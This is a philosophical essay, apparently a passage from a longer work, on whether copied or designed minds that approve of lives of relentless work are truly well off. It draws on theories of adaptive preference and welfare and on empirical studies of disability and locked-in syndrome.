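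A selected preference will therefore pass the best test for adapted preferences, and arguably nothing is wrong with it. Suppose a glassworks is unbearably hot for most people and hires only those who love heat. None of the staff has a distorted preference, and they may all enjoy working there. The owner goes wrong only if he cites their opinion as evidence that the temperature would suit everyone, or as a reason to refuse other townspeople who ask for a cooler place to work. Either would be a sampling error, because he hired the staff for their love of heat. Some philosophers argue that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. The case of Cora's clan gives this view some support, because anyone troubled by the clan's contentment has to explain why without mentioning adaptation.

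But Cora's comfortable childhood matters a great deal here, and a real employer wouldn't ask about it. Suppose 10,000 lawyers apply for scanning, and 1,000 of them have learned from hardship to expect little. If 20% of that group accept the employer's terms, compared with 1% of the other 9,000, the candidates for copying will be 200 people from the first group and 90 others. The first group makes up 10% of the applicants but 69% of the candidates. Selecting for willingness can therefore favor people with the preferences that Elster and Sen distrusted, and an employer who expected pay to stay low would have little reason to screen them out.

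A copy's preferences can also change after it wakes up. In its tenth year it might begin to tire of contracts, find that it can't afford to leave, and talk itself back into loving them. It would then be in Ann's position, however happy its founder's childhood was. Hardship may explain why it is still glad in the eleventh year, even though selection explains why it was glad on the first day.

### The charge of paternalism

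An objector might also say that twelve hours a day of contract law is a poor life even for someone who truly wants it. A defender of mass copying will call this paternalistic, because Cora is a competent adult, nothing in her past casts doubt on her preferences, and people who would hate her job are telling her she doesn't know what is good for her. Monks and mountaineers get similar advice, and we don't usually think they have to take it.

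Nussbaum and Khader have both tried to answer this charge. Nussbaum would give the copies the opportunity to rest without making them use it. Khader argues that suspecting a preference is adaptive gives us reason to talk to the person and improve her conditions, but not to overrule her. She also warns against assuming that people who accept bad terms have stopped thinking for themselves, since many are making the best tradeoff they can see.

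These answers could be affordable even in a subsistence economy if the copies love work as much as they say. An employer could then give each of them the right to one paid day off a week at almost no cost, because hardly any would take it. An employer who objects to the expense must expect many of them to take the day off.

The charge also has less force against limiting further copying than against interfering with the copies' lives. A limit would stop Cora from doing something she wants to do, and she could fairly complain about that. But it wouldn't overrule any copy's judgement about its own life, because the copies it prevented would never exist.

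### Servants who want to serve

In Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, diners meet a cow-like animal designed to want to be eaten and able to tell them so. Arthur, one of the diners, thinks it would be heartless to eat an animal that invites him to. Zaphod replies that it is better than eating one that doesn't want to be eaten. Arthur can't find a flaw in this argument and decides not to think about it.

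The tests for adaptive preference don't help Arthur much. The animal didn't start out hoping for a long life and then give up, as the fox gave up on the grapes. Better pasture wouldn't change its mind, and it would endorse its wish to be eaten on reflection. At most, Arthur could say that being eaten is inconsistent with the animal's flourishing. His unease seems to be about the people who made the animal want to be eaten.

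The philosopher Steve Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, quotes the scene and says that making this particular animal would probably be wrong. But he defends making artificial people who love to serve us in less drastic ways, a position he first argued for in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007). He imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which builds a person to almost any specification when somebody presses a button, and he works along the buttons one row at a time:

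1. A button combines a couple's DNA and produces an ordinary baby. This seems no worse than the fertility treatments we already use.
2. The next button makes a similar person out of metal and plastic. The material shouldn't matter.
3. Another makes a person who dislikes tobacco and takes unusual pleasure in mathematics. Parents already try to bring up their children that way.
4. Another makes a person who enjoys nothing so much as making other people happy.
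5. The last row makes people who take great joy in looking after your children, folding clean laundry or running a good sewer.

Most of us would like to stop before the last step, and the obvious place is the third, where the maker starts choosing what the person will want, which seems to rob the person of autonomy. Petersen replies that natural selection might one day produce humans who love mathematics and don't care for tobacco, and nobody would call them less free than we are. The Person-o-Matic could build a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of one of them. If the evolved person is free and the duplicate isn't, then two identical people differ in freedom only because of their origins, which Petersen finds very hard to believe. He uses the same argument at the fourth step, and at the fifth he argues that what a person is built to love makes no difference to how freely she pursues it.

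He also denies that we use the laundry-lover merely as a means, since she is pursuing her own ends while she folds our shirts. He accepts that we would have some obligations to her. If she reasoned her way out of her love of laundry, it would be wrong to make her continue. If everyone else stopped wearing clothes, we would have to give her unnecessarily dirty ones to wash. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue more generally that we would probably owe such beings more than we owe human strangers, because we are responsible for their existence, much as parents are responsible for a child's.

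Petersen isn't sure that the laundry-lover's life is less fulfilling than a sculptor's. Even if it is, the non-identity problem makes it hard to say that creating her wronged her. He allows that it might still be better to press the sculptor's button than hers, but we could press both. If it is wrong to add a good life to the world because there could be better ones, most parents should never have had children. Like Hanson's reason for making another copy, this argument leaves open how many such people we should make and how they would affect everyone else's wages.

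Petersen rules out designing people who will be miserable, or who crave killing or dangerous work. He also admits that he sometimes still feels there is something "ethically fishy" about the buttons he defends.

### What a willing servant might lack

Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, think the fishy feeling points to a real problem. They worry especially that people will make minds as morally important as our own and build in a cheerful readiness to sacrifice themselves for their makers. They imagine Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument whose deepest wish is to dive into the Sun and send back data as it dissolves. It knows that its makers gave it this wish and is delighted that they did. They argue that eagerness to die for trivial data would show that Sun Probe doesn't value itself as the equal of the people it serves.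 So they propose that designers give such minds self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those the designers would impose.

Sun Probe's makers also arrange for it to feel intense pleasure as it dissolves. That might be enough for a merely sentient creature. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that if AI systems are persons, they deserve more than sentience alone would entitle them to, so treating them as merely sentient would seriously wrong them. Something similar would apply to a contented copy of a lawyer, who is plainly a person if emulations are conscious at all.

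A spur that ends after checking one contract looks rather like Sun Probe, since it gives up its existence for something trivial. A defender can say that the spur doesn't undervalue itself, because it expects nearly everything it cares about to continue in the em it was copied from. This is a good answer if the spur believes it for its own reasons, but a weaker one if employers have kept copying whichever ems were most easily persuaded.

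In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) tries to show that something is wrong with creating willing servants even when they don't have to die. He grants the defender that his imagined AI servants enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave at any time, though they won't want to. They also have these desires from the start, so nobody has brainwashed them out of earlier ones. Bales argues that making them still impairs their autonomy, because everything they want depends on what somebody else wants. For example, such a servant wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean floor.

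He compares the AI servant with a wife in an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and seems to lack self-respect. But even she must have some wishes of her own, unlike the AI servant.

Bales also answers Petersen's duplicates, using an example from Alfred Mele in which a dean hypnotises a relaxed graduate student until her psychology matches that of her most industrious classmate. The two students are now alike in every relevant way, but only the classmate seems to be running her own life. So people who are exactly alike can differ in autonomy because of how they came to be that way.

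The example is less decisive than it looks, because the dean overrode a student who already existed and wanted other things. Petersen had suggested that we object to designed servants because we confuse them with brainwashed people. Bales replies that a maker can also disrespect someone's agency when creating her, by directing her whole will toward his own wishes. That reply will mainly persuade people who already share his assumption that autonomy depends partly on how others have treated us, which he acknowledges is controversial. Like Petersen, he ends by admitting that he might be wrong.

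Even if Bales is right, his argument hardly applies to Cora's copies. They want their contracts to be good for the contracts' sake, they remember a family and friends, and nobody designed the woman they were copied from. The argument would apply better to someone who had always wanted only to please her employer, like the docile workers Caplan expects.

### Breeding and editing

An employer who starts with Cora might end up with a willing servant without designing anybody. Petersen and Bales both discuss Labradors, which people have bred to love fetching things. Petersen thinks they show that an animal's desire can be its own even though somebody else planned it. Bales doesn't object to Labradors, because they have plenty of other desires and often want to fetch long after their owners have had enough.

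Suppose Cora wants four hours of leisure a day. Her copies' preferences diverge as they work, and every month the employer makes the next batch only from the copy that asks for the least time off. That copy always asks for 2% less than its predecessor did. After a hundred months, the copies want about half an hour a day. No one has edited or threatened any of them. Each change came from a copy's own experience, as changes in anyone's taste do.

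Sober's classroom no longer fits this case very well. The philosopher Karen Neander argued against Sober that repeated selection helps explain why later individuals have the traits they do, because each round determines what the next can start from. A single round only finds Cora, but a hundred rounds can produce somebody who would never have existed without a breeder. The copies of the hundredth month want half an hour of leisure because that suits the employer. This is close to the history Bales objects to, in which someone has her desires because they serve her maker.

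Editing would be quicker. Suppose an employer takes a stored scan of Ann from before the lean years, edits it so that she will love working all year, and runs it. The em remembers longing for summers and is puzzled that they no longer appeal to it.

If the em is Ann, or close enough for her agreement to the copying to count as its own, then the employer has done to it roughly what the dean did to the student. If it is somebody new, he has overwritten nobody's wishes, but it never agreed to anything. So he can't rely on Ann's agreement and also say that there was nobody to brainwash. His best option is to get Ann to agree to the edit itself. Elster saw nothing suspect in people who deliberately reshape their own desires, and Ann might honestly decide that she would be happier if she liked work more. But if she is choosing for a copy and expects to keep her own summers, she isn't reshaping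 her own desires.

### Endorsement produced by training

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a case with no single original, like Ann, to ask for consent. Thousands of volunteers eagerly agree to have their brains scanned, and a company averages the scans to build an emulation called Emma, who isn't a copy of any one of them. She is incoherent at first, and the company uses the equivalent of millions of years of mental activity to turn her into a safe and useful worker. When she has a thought the company doesn't want, it adjusts her, partly by attaching fear or stress to the thought until she stops having it. At one stage the engineers tell her what she is, and she says she would like to leave. By the end, she holds her new values deeply and they feel like her own. The company has also given her an aversion to thinking about her values, so Bruckner's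 test is no use with her.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company probably wrongs Emma, including by brainwashing and exploiting her. They ask whether it could avoid these wrongs by making her a willing servant. They think the comparison with the Person-o-Matic fails, because nobody knows how to create a mind like Emma's with the right values already in place. The company has to shape her values step by step, and for much of that time there is already somebody whose values it is shaping.

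Asking for Emma's consent doesn't solve the problem either. Bradley and Saad point out that a process that produces her consent has to begin before she has given it. Her consent would also need to be informed, but the company tests her by deceiving her about whether she is still in the laboratory. They compare her to someone who offers a kidney to a stranger. Doctors want much better evidence of that person's consent than they would for routine treatment, because the operation harms the donor to benefit someone else. Emma also changes so much during training that her agreement at one point shows little about whether she would agree at another.

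*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) notes that training an AI system can also be compared to educating a child. Since the system couldn't exist without the training, it isn't clear that training alters somebody who was already there. That seems right about Emma's earliest stages, when there may be nobody to brainwash, but it poorly describes what the company does after she has asked to leave. Bradley and Saad extend their argument to near-future successors of today's language models, which they assume might have interests too. For those systems, it is much less certain when, or whether, there is anyone whose earlier wishes the training overrides.

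Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to give an AI specific motivations, though they think some ways of doing so may be. They also propose that if a mind can judge whether its own creation was good, its makers should design and treat it so that it will probably approve of having been created.

Designing copies to approve of their creation can be much cheaper than earning their approval through good treatment. Suppose a firm's jobs are worth −2 to the copies who do them. The firm could spend 10 a year on each copy to raise that to 4, and the copies would then be glad to have been made. A rival could spend 1 on an edit that makes its copies equally glad while their jobs are still worth −2. Both firms' copies would approve, but the rival would spend less. This is presumably why Bostrom and Shulman, when they advise against creating miserable minds that would approve of their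 creation, warn specifically about engineered consent to misery.

An inspector could catch the rival by restoring the copy as it was before the edit, putting it in the same post for a week and asking what it thinks. She could do the same for Ann with a scan from before the lean years. She couldn't do this for Cora, because there is no earlier Cora who wanted anything else.

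## Whether approving of one's life makes it a good one

The rival firm's copies are glad to exist, although their jobs are worth −2 to them. On some theories of welfare this could hardly happen, because editing the copies to approve of their lives would also have made those lives better.

We can compare the theories by applying them to one worker. A copy of Cora is awake for sixteen hours of each subjective day. It drafts contracts for fifteen of them, feeling mild strain for most of that time, and spends the other hour walking in a virtual garden. When someone with no power over it asks, it sincerely says that it would choose this life again.

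### How the hours feel

Hedonism about welfare is the view that a life goes well for someone to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, and that nothing else affects how well it goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes Jeremy Bentham's simple version, in which the value of an experience depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts.

Suppose an hour of mild strain is worth −1 and the walk is worth 6. If the copy gets no pleasure from its work, its day is worth 15 × (−1) + 6 = −9. If absorption in the work adds 2 to each hour, the day is worth 15 × (2 − 1) + 6 = 21. In either case, the copy might say it would choose this life again. For a hedonist, that answer is at most evidence of pleasure, and weak evidence if the copy would say the same about the −9 day.

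Approval matters more if what makes a feeling a pleasure is the attitude of the person having it. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, finds two accounts of pleasure in the classical utilitarians. Bentham thought that all pleasures share a pleasant feeling, which we recognise by introspection. Henry Sidgwick couldn't find any one feeling common to everything people enjoy, so he defined pleasure as a feeling that the person having it regards as desirable. James Mill had earlier sorted sensations by whether he wanted to stop them at once, wanted them to continue or didn't care. By that test, if the copy likes the strain, as some runners like the ache in their legs, the strain is a pleasure.

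But the copy has to like the experience while having it. A copy that wished almost every working hour would end sooner could still say at bedtime that it would choose the same life again. It might feel satisfied as it said so, and that satisfaction would also be a pleasure, but it would last only a minute or two.

Robert Nozick's "experience machine" is the best-known objection to hedonism. The machine would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank and believed they were real. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in. An em in a virtual office has real clients and colleagues, so its situation is different. But suppose an employer tests a copy by having it spend a year on contracts for an invented client. If the copy enjoys the year and never finds out, a hedonist has to say that the deception did it no harm. Sumner points out that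 people who discover such a deception are usually hurt and angry, which suggests that they cared about more than how things seemed. A hedonist can reply that caring about real achievements is a useful habit, because people who pursue only their own pleasure tend to get less of it.

### Getting what one wants

On a desire theory, a life goes well for someone to the extent that what she wants happens, even if she doesn't enjoy it or know about it.

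The copy wants to exist and to draft contracts, and it does both. Having these wishes satisfied may benefit it even if it doesn't enjoy the drafting. This is the most direct argument from approval to a good life, but it makes welfare suspiciously easy to achieve. Anyone who wants to exist already has that wish satisfied. If stronger desires count for more, an engineer could improve a copy's life by making it want to exist twice as much, without changing anything else about its day.

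Parfit's drug example shows the same problem. Every morning the drug gives you a very strong desire for more of it. Taking it brings no pleasure, but going without it is painful. The supply is free and will never run out. If each satisfied craving adds 1 to your welfare, fifty years of addiction add about 18,250, yet you seem to have no reason to start.

Desire theorists can respond by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole. Most people would rather not be addicts, so on this "global" version of the theory they are better off without the drug. The global version helps less with a copy that an employer has designed to crave contracts every morning. Someone offered Parfit's drug already has a preference about whether to become an addict, but the designed copy has never wanted any other life. If asked about its life as a whole, it says it would choose the same one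 again, so the global version counts its cravings in full.

Cora's copy is a better case for the desire theorist, since Cora loved drafting long before any employer took an interest in her. But making the copy still creates a desire and its satisfaction together. Creating a desire in order to satisfy it may be no more of an improvement than digging a hole in order to fill it in.

Desire theories also allow things to benefit people who never experience them. Suppose a spur wants its clan to win a lawsuit. It ends at five o'clock, and the clan wins a week later. On an unrestricted desire theory, the victory improves a life that is already over. Sumner thinks this sort of problem refutes desire theories, and that nothing can make our lives better or worse unless it affects our experience.

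### What a better-informed self would want

People also want things out of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who began training as a monk very young and can now become a cook or a gardener instead. He chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what the other lives are like. To handle such cases, some philosophers count only the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts.

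Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. He also imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation and no faults in his reasoning about how to get what he wants. We ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place, and he says clear fluids. On Railton's account, the facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, even though he finds them distasteful, and Lonnie-Plus only recognises this.

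Copy-Plus would know what long summers are like, what fifteen-hour days do to someone over ten years, and what other work the copy could learn to love. But Railton's question is about someone in the copy's actual circumstances, so if the only alternative is deletion, Copy-Plus might tell the copy to carry on with the job merely because it is the better of two bad options. To learn whether the life is worth living, we would also have to ask Copy-Plus whether it would want to live that life at all.

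Engineers could try something like this by copying the worker, giving the new copy a year of long summers and varied jobs, and asking what it would want if it had to return to the original post. Railton anticipates the difficulty that giving someone the missing information may change what they care about. The new copy might hate the old job because it had become a different sort of person rather than because it had learned something about the job.

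### Satisfaction that is informed and one's own

Sumner's own theory makes approval central. In *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics* (1996), he defines welfare as authentic happiness, meaning happiness that is informed and autonomous. Someone is happy, in his sense, when she endorses the conditions of her life or experiences them as satisfying.

A dissatisfied copy might still choose its life again if the alternatives were worse, so we would also need to know whether Cora's copy is satisfied with its life.

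The information requirement deals with people like the deceived businessman, whom Petersen (2008) discusses in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (This is not the Petersen who defends designed servants.) The businessman dies believing that his family love him, his neighbours respect him and his company is thriving, but he is wrong about all of it. *The Elements of Well-Being* points out that people can feel satisfied with their lives while deluded about almost everything in them. For Sumner, satisfaction is well enough informed when no further facts would change the person's assessment. If someone told the businessman the truth, he might decide that his life had been a farce or that it had been great anyway, and Sumner would accept either answer.

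Petersen objects that Sumner doesn't say which later assessment has authority. Suppose our copy learns that its client was invented. It isn't bothered in May but is bitter by June. It knows the same facts in both months, so the information requirement doesn't determine which reaction has authority.

Petersen also imagines a man who points a toy gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away. You would have run off if you had known it was a toy. He argues that on Sumner's theory you weren't badly off during the countdown, because your fear depended on a false belief. An employer who frightened copies with empty threats of deletion could likewise claim that they weren't badly off. It seems more sensible to count satisfaction as good for someone only if she is accurately informed, but to count terror as bad for her whatever caused it.

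The autonomy requirement addresses cases where indoctrination or exploitation has lowered people's standards. Sumner's examples, which resemble the earlier cases of adaptive preferences, include the hopeless beggar and the exhausted labourer, who in his view never had the chance to form their own values. Cora formed her values in comfort, so her copy probably meets the requirement if it can inherit her history. The rival firm's edited copies probably don't, though Petersen notes that Sumner leaves open exactly what autonomy is.

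This requirement has an odd result. Suppose an edited copy works beside Cora's copy, and both feel the same strain, take the same walk and give the same sincere answer about their lives. On Sumner's theory, Cora's copy has a good life, but the edited copy's satisfaction doesn't count towards its welfare. The edit may well have wronged the edited copy, but it is harder to believe that its days go worse for it than identical days go for Cora's copy. Without the requirement, though, the employer can create welfare by editing copies.

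### Goods that approval can't supply

As usually defined, objective list theories hold that welfare consists in having certain goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that are not just pleasant experiences or satisfied desires. On this view, a life with few of these goods is poor, however much the person living it approves of it.

Philosophers disagree about what belongs on the list. Perfectionists think the goods are whatever perfects human nature, so they have to decide whether an em still has one. On most lists, our copy's skill and knowledge of the law would count somewhat in its favor. It would do badly on friendship and play, because it has only one hour a day for them, and on freedom if it cannot quit.

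An objective list theorist can say with some confidence that the copy's life is poorer than a life with friends and free evenings, but she may struggle to say whether it is better or worse than nothing. Besides knowing which goods are missing, she would need to know how much each good counts and what counts as bad, a subject on which philosophers have written much less. T. M. Scanlon doubted that anyone would ever find a general way to compare such different goods.

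People often complain that these theories are elitist, because they imply that something can be good for you even if you neither want nor enjoy it. One response is a hybrid theory, on which friendship and knowledge benefit people only if they also like or want them. Ronald Dworkin, who thought that Margo's last competent view should govern her care, defended a similar idea, the endorsement constraint, which holds that something in a person's life makes it better for her only if she endorses it. If this is true, the state can't improve people's lives by forcing them to live in supposedly better ways that they reject.

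The constraint makes approval necessary for a benefit but not sufficient. It lets a copy's skill count as a benefit if the copy values it, but not minding a lack of friends doesn't give the copy the benefits of friendship. So an employer who points to the copy's approval has met the constraint without showing that the life contains anything good.

*Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* (2003) argues, among other things, that no version of the constraint gives sensible answers when people change their minds about the value of their lives. Suppose our copy is glad of its skill for nine years and then decides that those years were wasted. If its later view counts, the nine years no longer count as having benefited it. An employer could then protect the copy's welfare by deleting it in the ninth year, before it changed its mind. If its view at the time counts, those years still benefited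 it, even if it was right to change its mind.

### The verdicts

| Theory | Verdict on the copy's life | What else we would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Undecided | Whether the work gives it more pleasure than strain |
| Unrestricted desire theory | Good, if it gets most of what it wants | What else it wants, and how strongly |
| Railton's informed desires | Undecided | Whether Copy-Plus would want this life or only prefers it to the alternatives |
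| Sumner's authentic happiness | Probably good | Whether it is satisfied, has the facts, and judges by its own standards |
| Objective list | Poor, but perhaps worth living | What is on the list and how much each item counts |
| Objective list with the endorsement constraint | No better than on the list alone | Which of the goods in its life it endorses |

On all of these theories, the copy's sincere answer is not enough to show that its life is good. It comes closest on the unrestricted desire theory and on Sumner's, but even there the copy might say it would choose the life again when it isn't satisfied or wants a great deal that it never gets.

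### An empty life and an unwanted one

John Rawls described a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If she is content and gets her wish, hedonists and desire theorists should say that her life goes well, and so should Sumner, provided that the desire is her own. An objective list theorist would probably call her life a waste.

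Readers tend to side with the list theorist, but some may be picturing the grass-counting mathematician as secretly bored or mentally ill. Similarly, Petersen suggests, following Fred Feldman, that people pity the deceived businessman partly because they can't help imagining the day he finds out. If we imagine the mathematician enjoying every lawn, some of us, but not all, will agree that her life is good. Few humans would be like her, but if anyone wanted to pay for lawn-counting, she could soon be copied a million times.

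For the opposite case, imagine a retired copy with loyal friends, a good library and long summers, none of which it enjoys or cares about. A strict list theorist would have to say its life is going well. Railton thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that her good might fail to engage her in any way. Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* illustrates the point with a woman who has a tedious job, a manipulative family and a religion that shames her. This example is a little too easy, since a manipulative family isn't good for anyone. The retired copy is a better test because its friends are kind, but it still seems wrong to insist that its life is good when it neither enjoys nor cares about anything in it.

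Fanciullo thinks something can be good for people even if they don't value it. He imagines someone who is always eating, dancing and reading with great enjoyment but doesn't value enjoyment. Her life still seems better than one spent staring blankly at a wall. Babies and dogs can also have good or bad lives, though they probably can't value anything in the relevant sense. He therefore requires only some positive feeling in connection with the supposed good. On this view, the retired copy has a poor life because it feels nothing for what it has. If it loved its friends' company but said its life was worthless because it no longer had work to do, it could be wrong.

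### Should we take the copy's word?

A defender of Cora's copy can argue that welfare is about how well a life goes for the one living it, so an account of the copy's welfare can't ignore the copy's own priorities. The copy knows from experience how the strain feels and thinks it worth bearing, as many surgeons and new parents do. Railton warns that some people may be "put together" so that they need unappetising things to flourish, and that denying this would be wishful thinking. The critics also rely on their own considered judgements, as every theory of welfare must. If the copy knows the facts and judges by its own standards, the critics seem to have little objection to its verdict beyond not wanting its life themselves.

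The best opposing argument starts from how a copy considers whether its life is good. The copy asks whether its contracts are useful, whether it enjoys its days and whether it has anyone to talk to, not merely whether it approves. As Aristotle noticed, we usually want things because we think they are good, rather than the other way round. If the copy's approval is a judgement about its life, that judgement can be wrong. Sumner already accepts this when the copy has been deceived, but the judgement could also be wrong if the copy knows all the facts and gives too little weight to fifteen hours of strain a day.

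Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, argues that Sumner's account of authenticity commits him to an extreme form of subjectivism. Kraut (2013), in *Human Diversity and the Nature of Well-Being*, rejects Sumner's rule that a theory of welfare must not rank some kinds of human life as richer than others for the people who live them. Kraut agrees with Sumner that many different kinds of life are good, so he need not think that everyone should live like a philosopher. But if we allow such rankings, a copy could be content and well informed and still have a much poorer life than it might have had.

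The argument against deferring seems stronger on welfare, because it explains how the copy could be wrong about its own life, as most of us have been at some point. The argument for deferring is stronger when the question is who should decide how the copy lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can hold very demanding views about what makes a life good and still oppose all paternalistic interference. We can therefore think the copy's life is going poorly and still let it decide whether to go on living.

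Knowing that the last copy would choose its life again, though, isn't enough for an employer to say that the next one will have a good life. He should at least find out what a copy's fifteen working hours are like.

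## What human evidence shows about wanting a life and enjoying it

We can't question ems yet, but psychologists and doctors have asked humans some related questions. Their studies measure three things that are easy to confuse: how people feel from moment to moment, how satisfied they are when they look back, and whether they want to go on living. When Cora's copy says it would choose its life again, its answer is some evidence about its satisfaction and its wish to go on living, but little evidence about how it feels from moment to moment.

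### Choosing the longer pain

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in water at 14°C for a minute. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for thirty more seconds while the water warmed by about a degree. For most of the students, this still hurt, but less. They expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two chose the long one, although it included all the pain of the short one and more.

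Seventeen students correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer, but these judgements had little to do with which trial students chose. Kahneman and colleagues think we remember an unpleasant episode roughly as an average of its worst moment and its last, which fits the choices. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly eased at the end of the long trial, 17 preferred that trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. In a second version of the experiment, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

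Suppose each of our copy's fifteen hours of drafting is worth −2, and it then goes to sleep. Its day is worth −30, and the average of its worst and last hours is −2. If its employer adds an hour of lighter work worth −1 at the end, the day is worth −31, but the average of the worst and last hours rises to −1.5. If the copy's memory works like the students', it will remember the longer day more favorably.

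A working day is much longer than ninety seconds, though. Kahneman and colleagues also expect duration to matter when an episode lasts much longer than people thought it would. The students in their experiment were comparing two pains, so the result shows that people can rank experiences wrongly, but not that they mistake bad lives for good ones.

The result complicates the idea that a copy gives better consent once it has done the job. Kahneman and colleagues imagine a doctor who could add a period of milder pain to the end of a procedure so that patients remember it as less unpleasant. Few patients would agree if the doctor described the plan, but most who had been through both versions would ask for the longer one. The philosopher John Broome discusses this problem in *More pain or less?* (1996). An employer faces the same problem if copies who have tried two schedules prefer the one with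 more strain.

### Wanting without liking

The students at least chose the trial they remembered as less unpleasant. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades studying a more basic gap, between being drawn to something and enjoying it. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human babies do, so researchers can estimate how much a rat likes a taste without watching whether it seeks more.

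In an experiment published in 1989, Berridge and two colleagues destroyed almost all the dopamine in some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating, but they still licked their lips as usual when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths. Berridge's group later tested mutant mice with more dopamine than normal. These mice ran more eagerly towards a sweet reward than ordinary mice but showed no more sign of enjoying it. In 2020, his laboratory stimulated part of the amygdala in rats when they were near a rod that gave them electric shocks, and the rats kept returning to touch the rod.

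Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks because he means a pull towards something, which can be quite unlike a considered wish. An addict may feel the pull of a drug while sincerely wanting to be rid of it. The copy's statement that it would choose its life again is a considered judgement, so these experiments don't show that it is wrong. They cast more doubt on an employer's evidence that his copies start work early and keep asking for more contracts. If he selects founders for this eagerness, he may get minds that feel a strong pull towards drafting but get little pleasure from it.

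### Lives that outsiders underrate

People who think a copy's life is bad can be wrong too. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people for *The disability paradox*. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most outsiders would think such lives undesirable.

Outsiders can badly underestimate how people rate their own lives. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, cites a study of people paralysed by injuries high in the spinal cord, 86% of whom rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17% of the emergency staff who treated such patients thought their own lives would be average or better if they were paralysed. The figures come from a list compiled by Not Dead Yet, a group that opposes assisted suicide and had an obvious reason to choose striking ones, but the gap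 is too big for that to explain.

The paradox has critics. An Australian study, *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, recounts Tom Koch's suggestion that social support, money, outlook and coping could explain Albrecht and Devlieger's findings. It also cites evidence that some people's well-being declines for a long time after they become disabled. *Do psychosocial factors modify the negative association between disability and life satisfaction* (Puvill, Kusumastuti and colleagues, 2019) found that, among 66,561 older Europeans living at home, those with disabilities tended to be less satisfied with their lives, though their satisfaction varied widely. *Health and Socio-Demographic Factors Affecting Happiness Among Korean Adults* describes disabled people as significantly less happy than others.

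Neither finding refutes Albrecht and Devlieger, because disability can lower people's average satisfaction but by far less than outsiders expect. We also need to know how satisfied other people in the same place are. *Life Satisfaction Among Individuals with Physical Disabilities in Saudi Arabia* reports that about 51% of its participants were dissatisfied with their lives. This isn't strong evidence against the paradox, because the same paper describes a study of 453 adolescents without disabilities, 78% of whom were dissatisfied.

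A more worrying objection is that people who say their quality of life is good may not be weighing the good things in their lives against the bad. Albrecht and Devlieger thought that people do this, but *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the wasting disease ALS who use feeding tubes, argues that they treat their disability as a given and report the good things they still experience. If Cora's copy answers in the same way, it may be reporting its skill and its walks in the garden and leaving out the strain. Its answer could then be honest without showing that its life contains more good than bad.

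### Locked in

People with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes. In one survey cited in *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, 35.8% of healthy people said they would want doctors to withdraw treatment if they were in this condition, and 38.9% were unsure.

Three studies asked people with severe paralysis about their quality of life. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to members of a French association for patients with locked-in syndrome (*A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, 2011). Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues surveyed people through the same association in 2007 and followed up with them in 2013 (*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, 2015). Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues interviewed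 people with advanced ALS at home in Poland for three or four hours each, and many answered by picking out letters with an eye-tracking device (*An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, 2019).

All three teams used the same scale, from −5 for the worst period of the person's life to +5 for the best (in the French surveys, the best before the illness).

| Survey | People contacted | People who rated their lives | Ratings | Wish to be kept alive |
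|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno and colleagues | 168 | 65 | 47 at 0 or above, 18 below | Half of the happy group and 14% of the unhappy group wanted resuscitation |
| Rousseau and colleagues | 197 | 46 in 2007, 39 in 2013 | Median 1.5, then 3 | Of 23 who wanted resuscitation in 2007, 15 still did in 2013 |
| Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues | 103 | 19 | 11 above 0, 8 below | 17 would choose an invasive ventilator again |

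In the first survey, 47 of the 65 locked-in people who gave all the answers the researchers needed were happy. This is usually reported as 72% of locked-in people being happy, but another 103 people either didn't reply or left out needed answers. The share of all 168 who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if everyone in that group was unhappy, to 89%, if everyone in it was happy. Bruno and colleagues suspect that people with the worst lives were less likely to reply. Those who returned incomplete answers were in more pain than the other respondents. Many respondents also needed a carer's help to answer, which makes it hard to complain about their lives.

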